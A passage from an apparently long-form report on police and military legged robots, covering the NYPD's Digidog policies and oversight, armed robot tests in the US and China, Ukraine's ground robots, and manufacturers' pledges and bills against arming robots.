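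The second omission is odd, because the police had already adopted the rule critics most wanted and had not told them. The first is more worrying, because an officer who followed the guide could have sent out the robot without the approval that the public had read about, though the inspector general did not report that this happened. The department also acknowledged that it had no written procedure specific to Digidog for preventing misuse. Staff tested the robots and charged their batteries twice a week, but no document required them to.

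The camera policy also repeated the usual assurance that there were no known health and safety issues. Boston Dynamics' user guide warns of broken bones, amputated fingers and death, and tells untrained people to stay at least two metres away. The inspector general added the risk of fire from the robot's lithium-ion battery, which electric bicycles and phones also carry. The battery is a minor point, but the department could have found the other warnings in the guide.

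The manufacturer also lists "home environments" among the places where Spot should not work, and the police told the council in December 2023 that they had used Digidog inside a residence that July. How serious this was depends on the reason for the warning. One reason is that untrained people may come too close to the robot, which is a real danger in a small flat with a frightened person inside. Another is that the robot may interfere with radio reception in homes, which hardly matters during a siege. Read literally, the warning would rule out much of what police buy the robot for, because people often barricade themselves at home. The company sells a version for public safety work, so it has some responsibility for clarifying the warning. But the police should have told the public about the warning and explained why they thought the risk acceptable.

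### What the police accepted

The department's public position changed little. At the council hearing in December 2023, it maintained that the act did not require a separate policy for "each type of hardware that deploys a given surveillance technology". When the inspector general's report came out in May 2024, a police spokesperson thanked the agency for it, while Jerome Greco of the Legal Aid Society criticised the police for introducing such tools "in careless, rapid succession", according to City & State (2024). The magazine also noted that the department had recently followed the full procedure for a different tool, posting a new draft policy and opening 45 days of comment after Adams announced a trial of gun-detecting scanners in the subway.

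The inspector general had made seven recommendations, beginning with a separate policy for Digidog. Jocelyn Strauber, who then headed the Department of Investigation, told the council in February 2025 that the police had accepted five and rejected two that the act did not explicitly require (citymeetings.nyc's *Recommendations from DOI's 2023 report on NYPD surveillance technologies* (2025)). The rejected recommendations were to describe the unequal effects of each technology itself and to track officers' use of the tools to make sure it followed policy.

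Acceptance did not lead to a policy for Digidog. Council member Yusef Salaam was still complaining that month about vague policies that grouped several tools together, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Recent reports and ongoing challenges in NYPD's compliance with the POST Act* (2025). In May 2025 the council passed Local Law 56, which amended the act to require a policy for every new and distinct surveillance technology and to make each policy address the unequal effects of the technology itself. On 4 February 2026 the department updated all of its policies and published a separate one for its remote-controlled robots, 20 months after the inspector general had asked for one for Digidog.

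The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026) lists five of the seven recommendations from 2024 as fully implemented. These include the recommendation on unequal effects, which the police had refused until the amendment required it. A sixth lapsed because the department no longer has the K5. The police still reject the recommendation on tracking use, which remains optional under the law.

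### The policy of February 2026

The new policy covers Digidog and two tracked robots, PackBot and the smaller Avatar. In it, the department says it wrote a separate policy "due to the differing functionality" of these machines, which is close to what the inspector general had argued since 2022. The table compares the new policy with the older camera policy and the officers' guide. "None listed" means the inspector general's account of the older policy contains no such rule.

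| Subject | Camera policy, 2021 to 2023 | Officers' guide, undated | Robot policy, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No ban | Banned | Robots carry none and should not serve as weapons |
| Surveillance | None listed | Banned | Banned |
| Routine patrol | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Crowd control | None listed | None listed | Banned |
| Facial recognition | Banned | Banned | Not used |
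| Recording | No video or sound; nothing on other data | None listed | No video, sound or sensor data |
| Manual operation | Described as remote-controlled | None listed | Trained operator at the scene directs the robot throughout |
| Who authorises use | Chief of Department only | Not stated | A supervisor in one of two specialist units |

Most rows show more disclosure or a tighter rule, but the last shows a looser one. A supervisor in the Emergency Services Unit, which handles sieges and rescues, or in the Technical Assistance Response Unit now decides whether a robot is appropriate. The older policy already let these supervisors decide when to use the other cameras it covered, but it had a special approval rule for Digidog. Digidog lost that rule when it got its own policy, a change that was not among the inspector general's seven recommendations.

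There is a reasonable case for the change, since a siege can move quickly and the Chief of Department may know less about robots than the supervisor at the scene. But under the old rule, the person who approved using a controversial robot was senior enough to answer for it in public. The rule also kept the decision away from the units that operate the robots, which are probably the most eager to use them. To avoid delays, the department could have let supervisors act in an emergency and required them to notify the chief afterwards.

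The rule on weapons is now public, but its wording is weaker than in the officers' guide. The guide stated that a robot "will not be used as a weapon or equipped with any weapons". The new policy states that the NYPD's robots "are not designed for or equipped with any weaponry", which makes no promise about the future. Its health and safety section later states that the robots should not be used as a weapon, to cause harm intentionally, or underwater. Under the 2020 act, the police could change these rules with an addendum and no public comment. A council bill introduced in 2021 would have banned armed police robots.

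Some of the inspector general's 2024 objections still apply to the new policy. It mentions gas and radiation sensors, but its description of the robots' capabilities omits the laser scanner and the three-dimensional models it produces. The only possible reference to the scanner is a warning to avoid direct exposure to lasers. The police may have stopped using it, but the policy does not make this clear. The department also states that it uses no "biometric measuring technologies" with these robots, while listing thermal cameras among their equipment. In 2024 the inspector general called a similar statement about Digidog false because the robot has a thermal camera. Whether body heat counts as biometric is debatable, but the inspector general's office has listed the recommendation for a separate policy as implemented with this wording in place.

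The safety section is much better than the single sentence it replaced. It covers collisions, pinched fingers, falls and battery fires, and says that misuse can kill. But it tells staff to keep "a safe clearance" without giving the manufacturer's distance. It also says a robot that suddenly falls would stay mostly where it was, which is not true of Spot on a staircase. The ban on home use now applies to "routine home environments", which would leave the police free to send a robot into a flat during a siege.

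The department also states that it does not seek a court's permission to use the robots because it uses them only in emergencies. Courts waive the usual warrant requirement in an emergency, so this reasoning is sound for a hostage-taking. It fits less well with another use the policy lists, "evidence searches at inaccessible locations", because some of these searches may leave plenty of time to ask a judge.

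### What outsiders can check

Anyone can now compare the police's published rules for Digidog with the manufacturer's manual or a bystander's posted video. In 2021 the public couldn't do this, because it had only a few clips and a paragraph about cameras. If somebody films the robot at a demonstration now, the police can no longer answer that no published rule forbids using it there.

Checking what happened indoors is much harder. The department does not record the robot's video, sound or sensor readings, although it acknowledges that some of the robots may be able to record. This protects the people whose homes the robot enters, and many critics of police surveillance would want it, but it also leaves no robot footage to show whether the operator kept control throughout or what officers saw before they decided to go in. The public can request records about the robots under the state's Freedom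 of Information Law, but the department says it will have no video or sound to provide.

The most useful record is probably a log in which staff write down the date, time, place, purpose, operator and authorising officer whenever they take equipment to a scene. With the log, an outsider could count deployments, check whether the stated purposes were really emergencies, and look into the 2021 complaint that the robot goes mainly to poor neighbourhoods. The policy does not commit the department to publishing it. The department writes that it does not believe the robots affect any group disproportionately, citing its safeguards, but it gives no figures on where it has sent them.

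The inspector general can ask for such records, but has not always received them. In 2024 the office asked how the K5 trial had gone, but had received only a deployment plan by the time it published its report. By April 2026 it could report that the police had provided everything it requested for its open investigations. The office has not reviewed Digidog's use again in that time. Its later reports, up to the end of 2025, covered drones, a police unit called the Community Response Team, police posts on social media and the department's database of alleged gang members.

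In April 2026 the office also had only an acting inspector general, and the Department of Investigation had only an acting commissioner. According to *Mayor Mamdani Is Not Doing Enough on NYPD Oversight* (Sussman, 2026), the department said it was waiting for a new commissioner, who would appoint the inspector general. A spokesman for Zohran Mamdani, who had succeeded Adams as mayor, said Mamdani had never made a campaign promise about the office.

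## Rifles on legged robots, 2021 to 2026

New York's police rules keep weapons off Digidog, and Boston Dynamics forbids its customers to arm Spot. But Ghost Robotics, which sells mainly to armed forces and governments, let a gun company mount a rifle on its Vision 60 in 2021. American and Chinese troops have since fired rifles and rockets from legged robots, most of them made by Ghost Robotics or by Unitree of China. Martina (2026) reported in the Reuters investigation *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* that both companies drew on research funded by the US Army.

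Announcements about armed legged robots tend to blur the differences between demonstrations, trials, fielding and combat use. In a demonstration, a maker or an army shows a robot under conditions it has chosen. In a trial, soldiers use the robot to find out whether they want it. Fielding means that units receive it as regular equipment, and combat use means that they send it against an enemy. Armed legged robots have appeared in demonstrations, in American trials and in Chinese exercises. Exercises are the hardest to classify because an army can train with either a prototype or standard equipment.

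### SPUR, a rifle with an operator

On 11 October 2021, SWORD Defense Systems, a company of former special operations soldiers, unveiled the Special Purpose Unmanned Rifle (SPUR) at an Army trade show in Washington. The rifle sat in a module on the back of a Vision 60 legged robot. It appeared to be the first real weapon on a robot of this kind, according to TWZ's *Robot Dogs Now Have Assault Rifles Mounted On Their Backs*.

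The module weighs about 7.7 kg, holds ten rounds and has a thermal camera and 30-times zoom, Silicon Canals reported. In its press release, SWORD Defense (2021) gave a range of up to 1,200 metres with 6.5 mm Creedmoor, a cartridge for precise long-distance shooting. That range probably reflects the cartridge more than the robot. At 1,200 metres, an aiming error of a tenth of a degree puts the bullet two metres to one side, enough to miss a person, and SWORD published no test results with its announcement. Ghost Robotics has an answer to the worry that a walking machine makes a poor gun platform. Its chief executive, Jiren Parikh, had told TWZ a year earlier that the robot recalculates the forces on each leg 2,000 times a second when somebody shoves it.

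According to SWORD, a trained service member at a control station loads, fires, unloads and makes safe the rifle over an encrypted radio link, and software and hardware safety devices otherwise restrict it. SWORD said that SPUR "cannot engage any actions without a human-in-the-loop". Ghost Robotics told TWZ that the operator controlled the weapon entirely. Parikh said in *US military may get a dog-like robot armed with a sniper rifle* that "there is no autonomy or AI". He added that customers chose the robot because it could cross difficult ground or climb stairs to a good firing position while its operator stayed out of the line of fire.

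Parikh's denial holds for the gun but not for the robot carrying it. Ghost Robotics' patrol robots could already follow a set route, walk around obstacles and alert a person to a possible intruder. So an armed Vision 60 could, in principle, walk to its firing position without a driver before a person took control of the rifle. TWZ noted at the time that makers already sold rifle sights that detect a target and lock on to it, so the gun might not stay fully manual for long.

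Armies also had a practical reason to automate more. A patrol robot saves labour because nobody has to steer it, but an armed one almost certainly needs an operator again to aim and authorise the shots, as Popular Science's *Ghost Robotics now makes a lethal robot dog* pointed out. If software looks for targets and calls the operator only when it finds one, the army still saves much of that labour.

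### Rockets on commercial robots

Some of the armed robots that followed carried rocket launchers. In 2022 Russia showed one called the M-81, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *China’s Military Is Developing Robotic War Dogs* (2025) describes as a modified Unitree. Martina reported that US Marines attached a launcher to a Unitree Go1, a small commercial robot, in September 2023 so they could fire it remotely. The launcher was a 66 mm M72, which infantry use against armoured vehicles.

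A launcher like this has almost no recoil because the exhaust leaves through the open back of the tube, so it suits a light robot. It also fires only once. Neither case shows any sign of target detection. The Marines' test showed mainly that a commercially available robot can carry an anti-tank weapon.

### The Marines' target-detecting gun mount

A *remote weapon station* is a powered gun mount that a person aims and fires from a distance. Some now include software that searches for targets, and in May 2024 one of these was reported on legged robots belonging to Marine Forces Special Operations Command (MARSOC). Eric Shell of Onyx Industries, which makes the SENTRY mount, told Altman and Parken (2024, *Rifle-Armed Robot Dogs Now Being Tested By Marine Special Operators*) that MARSOC had two Vision 60s fitted with it, one firing 7.62 mm rounds and the other 6.5 mm Creedmoor. He said they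 were "doing tunnel work, as well as perimeter security", and that the Air Force was experimenting with others at Dyess, a base in Texas. He gave no range for either gun.

Shell's description made this sound like regular use, but MARSOC replied the next day that it was evaluating the robot and was "not fielding this capability at this time". It said weapons were only one of many possible payloads, and that Onyx's comments might reflect what the company was offering more than what MARSOC was doing. MARSOC's account of a trial should carry more weight, since it knows what its units are equipped with and Onyx had a product to sell. That same week the command over all American special forces said it was exploring "robotic dog-mounted systems", as White wrote in *US special forces testing lethal Q-UGVs*.

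The mount combines daylight and infrared cameras on a powered gimbal, image-recognition software, and a device that works the rifle's trigger. From Onyx's account and those of its partners, an engagement runs like this:

1. **Detection.** The operator sets the left and right limits of the area to watch. The gimbal turns the cameras across it, and the software picks out people, vehicles and drones.
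2. **Tracking.** The software locks on to an object and follows it.
3. **Alert.** The system tells the operator that it has identified a target.
4. **Approval.** The operator decides whether to shoot.
5. **Shot.** The mount fires the rifle on an electronic command.

Tracking is the hardest of these on a moving robot. A bullet takes about 0.4 seconds to travel 300 metres, and a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers six metres in that time, so the gun has to aim at where the drone will be. It also has to correct for the robot's movement. Engineers have solved versions of this problem on other vehicles. AimLock, an American company, sells a mount for small tracked robots that corrects for the movement of the target and the robot, the distance and the weather, according to the defence publication Janes. The U.S. Army's *Army Armaments Center develops new counter-UAS capability* (2026) describes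 a weapon station that uses a vehicle's sensor readings to hit small drones while the vehicle is moving. A legged robot can avoid part of the problem by standing still to shoot.

Onyx's claims about detection and tracking are therefore easy to believe, though MARSOC has published no results for SENTRY. It is less certain that a human must approve firing, because descriptions of the mount conflict. Shell said that a human decides whether to engage. Onyx promised automated detection and recognition with a human kept in the loop, in an announcement carried by sUAS News (2024). But Scopex, a French distributor, advertises on its sales page *Remote Tactical Sentry System* that an operator can "assign and forget" the system, which "can operate autonomously or be controlled remotely". In *U.S. Marines test autonomous robot dog with weapon system*, heise online interpreted this autonomous mode as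 allowing the robot to engage targets without prior human permission.

The phrase "assign and forget" on the sales page could mean only that nobody has to watch the screen. Scopex lists the system's autonomous functions as scanning, detecting, classifying, tracking and reporting, and shooting is not on the list. But OKSI, which developed the mount with Onyx, advertises its work for the Pentagon as meant to "enhance true autonomy". MARSOC does not claim to have used an autonomous firing mode, and says it follows Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons.

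Because the gun fires on an electronic command, the mount could work the same way whether a person or a program sent it. Unless a physical lock on the trigger circuit prevents a program from firing the gun, human approval is required only because someone configured the software to wait for it. A video of the robot firing would not show whether a person or a program sent the command. An approval step also does not guarantee that the operator exercises much judgement, which researchers have tested separately.

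### The Army's Lone Wolf

In July 2023, the US Army showed lawmakers a Vision 60 robot it called "lone wolf". The Army was fitting the robot with sensors for scouting, and an Army manager told Janes (2023) that the Army was exploring whether to add its new infantry rifle, the XM7.

By August 2024 the Army had demonstrated a Vision 60 with an AR-15-type rifle on a small turret, at Operation Hard Kill, a counter-drone event at Fort Drum in New York. *Robot Dog With Gun Turret For Hunting Aerial Drones* (Trevithick, 2024) describes a large sight marked "Lone Wolf", probably with thermal vision, and a laser aiming device on its side. The turret bore the logo of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. In the Army's video, people appear to control the gun from tablets. Trevithick could not establish how much of the targeting was automatic, but he thought some automation highly desirable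 against drones.

That September, the Army tested a robot with what looked like the same turret at the Red Sands test centre in Saudi Arabia. Press reports described it as an AI-enabled gun for shooting down drones, as did Military.com's *Army Testing Robot Dogs Armed with Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rifles in Middle East* (2024) until the Army corrected it. The robot was one of several systems tested there for purposes other than countering drones, alongside 15 counter-drone systems. Its rifle engaged several static ground targets. The Army would not say what it might use the robot for.

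The mistake matters because shooting at drones is the easiest use of an armed robot to justify. Drones are fast, which favours automatic aiming, and they have nobody on board. A static target on the ground represents a person or a vehicle. The counter-drone label has persisted, and a year later 24/7 Wall St. was still describing an American test of an AI-controlled anti-drone turret.

Accounts of the two events do not give a firing range or establish who chose the targets. The table lists what the makers or the Army have said about each step.

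| Step | SPUR, 2021 | SENTRY, 2024 | Lone Wolf, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Operator, through cameras | Software, according to Onyx | Not disclosed |
| Keeping the gun on it | Operator | Software, according to Onyx | Not disclosed |
| Alerting the operator | No such function announced | Software, according to Onyx | Not disclosed |
| Approving the shot | Operator, according to both makers | Operator, according to Onyx; a distributor also advertises autonomous operation | Not disclosed |
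| Firing | Remote command | Remote command | Remote command, judging by the Army's video |
| Stage reached | Demonstration | Trial | Demonstration, then trial |

An Army spokesman had earlier told Military.com that such demonstrations do not necessarily lead to formal programmes. None had by December 2025, when the American military still had no requirement for legged robots, armed or not, according to Roaten's *Ghost Robotics unveils new robotic arm for UGV*. A requirement is the formal statement of need that normally comes before a large purchase. Individual units do buy the robots. Ghost Robotics has shipped about 1,000 Vision 60s, mostly to military and government customers, who use them for surveillance and searches.

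### China's armed robots

Chinese state media have shown armed legged robots more often than the Americans have, but with less explanation. The best-known footage comes from an exercise with Cambodia in May 2024. *Chinese military's rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress* (Shane, 2024) reports that state television showed a robot of about 50 kg carrying and firing an automatic rifle. Military.com identified the gun as a variant of the QBZ-95, a Chinese assault rifle, and reported that the robot took part in breaching operations alongside infantry. The robots were Unitree B1s, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks.

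A Chinese soldier said on television that the robot could replace people in "reconnaissance and target strikes". Shane wrote that it could perform many tasks autonomously but did not say whether firing was one of them. None of these accounts gives a range for the rifle or describes a targeting sensor. The exercise therefore showed only that the Chinese army could mount a rifle on a commercial robot and fire it near its own troops, which still suggests some confidence in the controls.

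In April 2025 the Chinese military released a video called "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come", in which soldiers run beside a robot that shoots at a target. A close-up shows the logo of the Go2, Unitree's small mass-market model. That July a vocational college in Chongqing posted footage of a military training event with two armed Unitree robots, one carrying a rifle and the other a rocket launcher that set a target on fire across an athletics field. In October another Chinese company's "Robot Wolf" machines appeared in coverage of mock beach landings.

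The 2026 exercises gave these robots a clearer role. From 30 May to 6 June, Chinese and Mongolian troops trained together in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China, against an imaginary armed group. *中蒙“草原伙伴-2026”陆军联合训练见闻* (杜 and 王, 2026), a report for the Chinese army's newspaper, describes drones and "robot wolves" providing covering fire in the final live-fire drill while a mixed team of snipers moved into position. Covering fire is meant to stop an enemy from shooting back and needs less precision than sniping, so it is a plausible first task for a gun on a small robot.

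China's defence ministry highlighted a different part of the training, as 杜, 孙 and colleagues (2026) reported in *中蒙“草原伙伴-2026”陆军联训提升联合遂行任务能力*. Troops and unmanned machines attacked together against live opponents, using lasers in place of bullets, and practised clearing trenches. Neither account explains who controlled the robots' guns. The headline of Udinmwen's *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (2026) says that an armed version of Unitree's AS2-W, which has wheels on its legs, had appeared in joint drills in Mongolia. This probably refers to the same exercise, but it gets the country wrong, and the Chinese reports name no manufacturer, so identifying the robot as an AS2-W needs better evidence.

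In July the Chinese army showed an urban assault exercise in which drones and ground robots scouted and crossed dangerous stretches ahead of the infantry, according to 24 Канал's *Робопси та безпілотники попереду, далі* (2026). The Ukrainian outlet illustrated its story with an AI-generated picture of a robot with a rifle, which is not evidence about the exercise. In August China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) presented similar footage of troops training with legged robots and drones.

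This much training suggests that the Chinese army wants soldiers used to working beside these machines, but it isn't evidence of how many units own them. In November 2024 the army invited bids for AI-powered legged robots that would scout in packs and clear explosives. Reuters, in *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs*, could not establish whether anyone had fulfilled the tender. Analysts whom Kharon consulted thought legged robots had limited battlefield use for now.

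It is also unclear how the army got its Unitree robots. The company says it does not sell to the military, and in 2022 it signed a pledge against weaponising robots. Kharon's procurement records point to universities as a possible route. At least eight of Unitree's university customers hold licences for secret defence research or manufacturing, and one, the North University of China, recorded its purchase in 2022 as being for "weapon science and technology". These records show that military researchers could easily obtain the robots, but not that any particular robot went from a university to an exercise.

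### American research, Chinese production

Unitree's robots owe much to research funded by the US military. From 2010 to 2020 the US Army funded a research alliance that included the University of Pennsylvania, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Boston Dynamics. In 2016 the Pennsylvania researchers removed the heavy central gearboxes and put motors in the legs, which made a robot better at sensing and reacting to the ground. MIT built on this and on its own work for DARPA, and presented a small robot called Mini Cheetah in 2019. Months earlier Ben Katz, who helped develop it, had published the design of its actuators, the motor units that move its joints. Katz told Martina that Chinese companies were selling copies online within six months.

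The case that Unitree drew on this work is strong. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, cited the MIT work and a Pennsylvania paper in his 2016 master's thesis, and called the MIT lab's contributions "pioneering". Katz said that the dimensions of Unitree's Go series matched Mini Cheetah's almost "to the millimeter". Unitree maintains that it developed its motors and controllers independently. Some of the American witnesses have a stake in this account, particularly Gavin Kenneally, who worked on the Pennsylvania project and now runs Ghost Robotics. But Katz chose not to produce his actuators, and Joao Ramos, another former MIT researcher, credited Unitree with the engineering that made mass production possible.

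The researchers published their findings openly, so nothing about this was improper. China gained its advantage in manufacturing. Unitree sold more than 18,000 legged robots in 2025 and lists the Go2 at $1,600. A Vision 60 costs more than $165,000, and some of its components still come from China. The US Army has earmarked more than $60,000 for four Unitree robots since 2023, according to The Wire China. For one purchase, the Army argued that no other available robot moved in the same way.

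In June 2024, weeks after the Cambodian exercise, the House of Representatives added a provision to its annual defence bill ordering the Pentagon to assess "the threat of rifle-toting robot dogs used by China". No member objected, but the provision still needed the Senate's agreement to become law. By May 2025, concern in Congress had moved from the rifles to Unitree. The House committee on China wrote to senior officials about the company's links with the Chinese state and its sales in the United States, including to prisons, and the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called for a ban.

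The American government took partial measures in 2026. In June the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies, which limits the American military's future use of Unitree's products but is not a sanction. A month later, Martina reported, the Federal Communications Commission barred new models of foreign-built legged and humanoid robots from the American market. These measures may protect American makers and reduce the risk of spying. They can do little about rifles on Chinese army robots, because the Chinese army needs neither American customers nor American permission to buy from companies in Hangzhou.

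### Why tracks and wheels do the fighting in Ukraine

Ukraine's army needs armed ground robots, but so far it has not chosen legged ones, at least on any scale. *These terrifying robots could be the future of war* (Noone, 2026) describes how drone operators killed five Russian soldiers who had slipped behind Ukrainian lines north of Dobropillya. They used three aerial drones and two ground vehicles carrying large-calibre machine guns, without sending in any troops. In July 2026 Ukraine also landed an armed ground robot, the ARK-1, on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, though the outcome of the raid is unclear.

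This combat use grew out of large-scale fielding. Ukraine has several thousand ground robots, and most of those on both sides resemble flatbed trolleys on caterpillar tracks. They began by carrying supplies to isolated positions and bringing back the wounded, and armies started using them to hold and retake ground once communications improved. There is little comparable evidence for legged robots. 24/7 Wall St. suggests in passing that Ukraine, like Russia, has modified commercial models, but it describes no mission. Speaking about future use, Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Noone that legged robots were much more likely than humanoids to reach the front line.

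Carrying capacity explains most of the gap. A Vision 60 weighs 51 kg and carries 10 kg, according to StrategyPage's *Armed Robotic Dogs Join the Marines* (2024). SPUR, with only ten rounds, takes up more than three-quarters of that capacity. A heavy machine gun such as the American M2 weighs about 38 kg without a mount or ammunition, so the robot cannot carry one. A tracked vehicle can be made bigger and heavier to carry more.

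Recoil would be a problem as well as weight. A 6.5 mm Creedmoor bullet weighs about 9 grams and leaves the barrel at roughly 820 metres a second, so its momentum is 7.4 kg·m/s. A Vision 60 with SPUR weighs about 59 kg, so each shot would push it backwards at about 13 cm a second, or slightly more including the propellant gas. Its legs can probably absorb that. A heavy machine gun fires about eight bullets a second, each weighing about 43 grams, at 890 metres a second. The recoil from the bullets alone would average about 300 newtons, against the robot's weight of 500 newtons, and would act high on its back, where it is most likely to tip the robot over.

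Battery life matters most for holding a position, which can mean waiting for hours or days. A tracked vehicle can switch off its drive motors and keep its gun at the same height. A legged robot uses power to stay standing, and Spot's battery, for comparison, lasts about 90 minutes. The robot could lie down to save power, but the gun would be lower, with a more limited view.

Price is only a partial explanation, because Unitree sells small legged robots for less than many rifle sights, and the Chinese army has already mounted a rifle on one. A $165,000 robot is still a lot to lose to a cheap drone, and twelve leg motors will always be harder to build and repair than a pair of tracks. But for an army willing to use commercial models, the limits are payload and running time.

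Legs should help most in tunnels and confined spaces, where Onyx said the Marines were using the robots, or on stairs, which Parikh mentioned. They have not solved the problem of operating on open ground under drone attack. Even drones with the latest machine vision struggle to find their way across the churned-up earth of no man's land.

Ukraine's armed vehicles also depend on a connection to their operators, usually through the Starlink satellite service, which is harder to jam than ordinary radio. Russia lost its own military access to Starlink in February 2026 and is working with China on ways to block the service. If they succeed, Ukraine could lose remote control of its armed robots. Tollast expects Ukrainian engineers to be working hard on machines that need no operator. Losing remote control would give an army a much stronger reason to remove the operator than any manufacturer has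 offered at a trade show.

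## Makers' promises and bills against arming robots, 2021 to 2026

In 2021 a gun company put a rifle on a Ghost Robotics machine, and no American law prevented it. In most of the country, no law would stop a police force from trying the same thing today. Boston Dynamics keeps weapons off its Spot robot mainly through the contract its customers must accept. Civil liberties groups have argued since 2021 that limits on police weapons should not depend on a seller's terms, and Boston Dynamics has also lobbied for legislation. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, and no other such bill has become law.

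### What buyers of Spot agree to

When Boston Dynamics began selling Spot online in June 2020, buyers had to agree not to arm it, according to CBS News. The company also vetted how they planned to use it. A vice president told the Associated Press that the company had turned down someone who wanted to put Spot in a haunted house (*Dog-like robots now on sale for $75,000, with conditions*, Daily Herald).

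Boston Dynamics' current *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale*, dated December 2025, prohibit buyers from intentionally using the robot to harm or intimidate a person or animal, as a weapon, or to enable a weapon. The company can enforce this because buyers own the robot but only license its software. If a buyer breaks the rule, the licence ends automatically and Boston Dynamics may disable some or all of the robot's functions. A fully disabled Spot cannot stand. The buyer also loses the warranty and the protection from claims for indirect losses that each side normally has, so in principle the company could sue over damage to its reputation.

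Boston Dynamics' terms place further obligations on American police. Before the first robot arrives, a department must adopt a policy on its use and publish the provisions, and the policy "should address" privacy, surveillance, civil rights and weaponization. Operators must take a training course, and the department must review a communications strategy with the company. Boston Dynamics asked less of the Massachusetts State Police in 2019, when the force would not say whether it had a policy. But the terms set no minimum content, so a department could deal with weapons in one vague sentence. The company may not press departments hard on their policies either. In March 2025 its spokesperson told Popular Science, for *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*, only that it "strongly" suggested publishing detailed policies.

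Wood (2021), in *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill*, points out that the terms do not define "intimidate". This matters for police use. In 2024 Massachusetts troopers sent Spot to corner a man in Hyannis who had taken his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. The trooper who drove the robot said the man "was stunned", according to a Bloomberg News story that Governing carried as *Police 'Robot Dogs’ Raise Concerns as More Departments Adopt Them*. Cornering someone with a machine is intimidating in the ordinary sense of the word. A company that sells robots for armed standoffs can hardly read the clause that broadly, so for police buyers the clause probably rules out little except weapons and deliberate injury.

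### A paintball gun in a gallery

In February 2021 MSCHF, an art collective in Brooklyn, fixed a paintball gun to a Spot it had bought and invited people online to take turns driving the robot and firing the gun inside a gallery. Boston Dynamics publicly condemned the project.

The 2021 version of Boston Dynamics' terms, which Wood quotes, had the same clause allowing the company to end the licence and disable the robot. MSCHF owned the robot, so Boston Dynamics could not take it back as it could have under the Massachusetts lease.

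Disabling a robot works well against an owner like MSCHF, which wanted as much attention as possible, but it would work less well against someone who armed a Spot quietly. Boston Dynamics would have to find out first, and its terms do not explain how it would switch off a robot whose owner keeps it offline. They also do not define "weapon". A paintball gun in an art gallery is close to a toy, but Isaacs and colleagues report that police outside the United States have used robots carrying paintballs, pepper spray and tear gas.

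Owners other than MSCHF modified their robots too. By late 2022, online videos showed unauthorised modifications to robots including Spot, according to Robotics 24/7's *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots*. These videos did more than the military's experiments to bring the manufacturers together.

### The open letter of October 2022

On 6 October 2022 six organisations published an open letter. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) was the first report of the letter and printed it in full. Boston Dynamics led the group. The other signatories were Agility Robotics, which makes two-legged robots; ANYbotics and Unitree, which make legged robots; Clearpath Robotics, which makes wheeled robots; and Open Robotics, which develops free software that many robot makers use.

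The signatories promised not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and not to support others in doing so. They agreed to review customers' plans when possible and to look into technical features that might reduce the risk, and they called on lawmakers to act. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, blamed "makeshift efforts by individuals" to arm commercial robots and said that policy had to prohibit this kind of misuse.

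The letter's signatories did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. This seems to exempt the bomb-squad robot that Dallas police armed in 2016. The phrase "general-purpose" also means the letter does not rule out robots designed as weapons from the start. The letter created no body to judge whether signatories had kept their promises. Open Robotics' promise not to support others in arming robots was almost impossible to enforce, since anyone can download its software.

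Unitree has been the hardest test of the pledge, since American and Chinese troops have both armed its robots. This does not prove that Unitree broke the pledge, because the soldiers added the weapons themselves. But a review of intended uses should catch buyers like the university that bought one of its robots for weapons research, and Unitree sells so many robots that it is hard to see how it could vet every buyer. The pledge may have kept Unitree from building guns into its robots, but it has not stopped others from adding them.

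The letter does not restrain companies that never signed it. Within two months of its release, a Chinese company had shown a legged robot, armed with a drum-fed machine gun, that a drone could drop into position, according to an update to Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022). Ghost Robotics did not sign either. Its chief executive, Jiren Parikh, had said in 2021 that the company would not dictate to government customers how they used its robots, although it sold only to the United States and friendly countries. Jeremy Elrod, the president of SWORD, which made the rifle for Ghost Robotics' robot, told Carpenter that it was for sale only to the military and "many, many years" away from police use, if ever. Some police agencies have evidently asked him about armed robots, since he also described what he tells those that do.

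### Why the makers want a law, and why EFF does not trust them without one

The makers defend their own rules on commercial grounds. Playter argued in 2021 that robots will succeed in the long run only if people see them as helpful tools and do not worry about being hurt. Wood thinks this is the wrong foundation because what makes a product commercially viable can change. The objection is fair, but the commercial motive has been steady so far. The wording of Boston Dynamics' weapons clause has barely changed since 2021, and there is no public record of a police force arming a Spot.

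Boston Dynamics' ban on arming its robots does not cover other companies' robots. An American Civil Liberties Union article republished by Common Dreams (2022) contrasted the ban with the rifle mounted on a Ghost Robotics machine. A police force that wanted an armed robot could buy one from another company.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that limits on arming robots should not be left to companies, even well-meaning ones. "It doesn’t matter who makes the gun", its researcher Beryl Lipton told Bloomberg News, because there are rules about how people may use guns in general. In 2026 EFF cited Skydio, one of the main suppliers of drones to American police, as an example. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, said on a podcast that Skydio had been wrong to give the impression that it would stop the military from arming its drones, and that writing such bans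 from an office in Silicon Valley was "ultimately misguided". Bry was talking about the military, and he did not commit Skydio to arming the police. But he dropped a limit that many people had taken for granted, and no legislature had a say in the decision.

Boston Dynamics largely accepts this argument. Its contract binds only the people who sign it, while a statute would also bind second-hand buyers and every rival manufacturer.

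### New York's bills

New York City Council members Ben Kallos and Vanessa Gibson introduced a bill against armed police robots on 18 March 2021, a few weeks after police took Digidog to a scene in the Bronx. Within a week, Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended the bill as a model for other governments.

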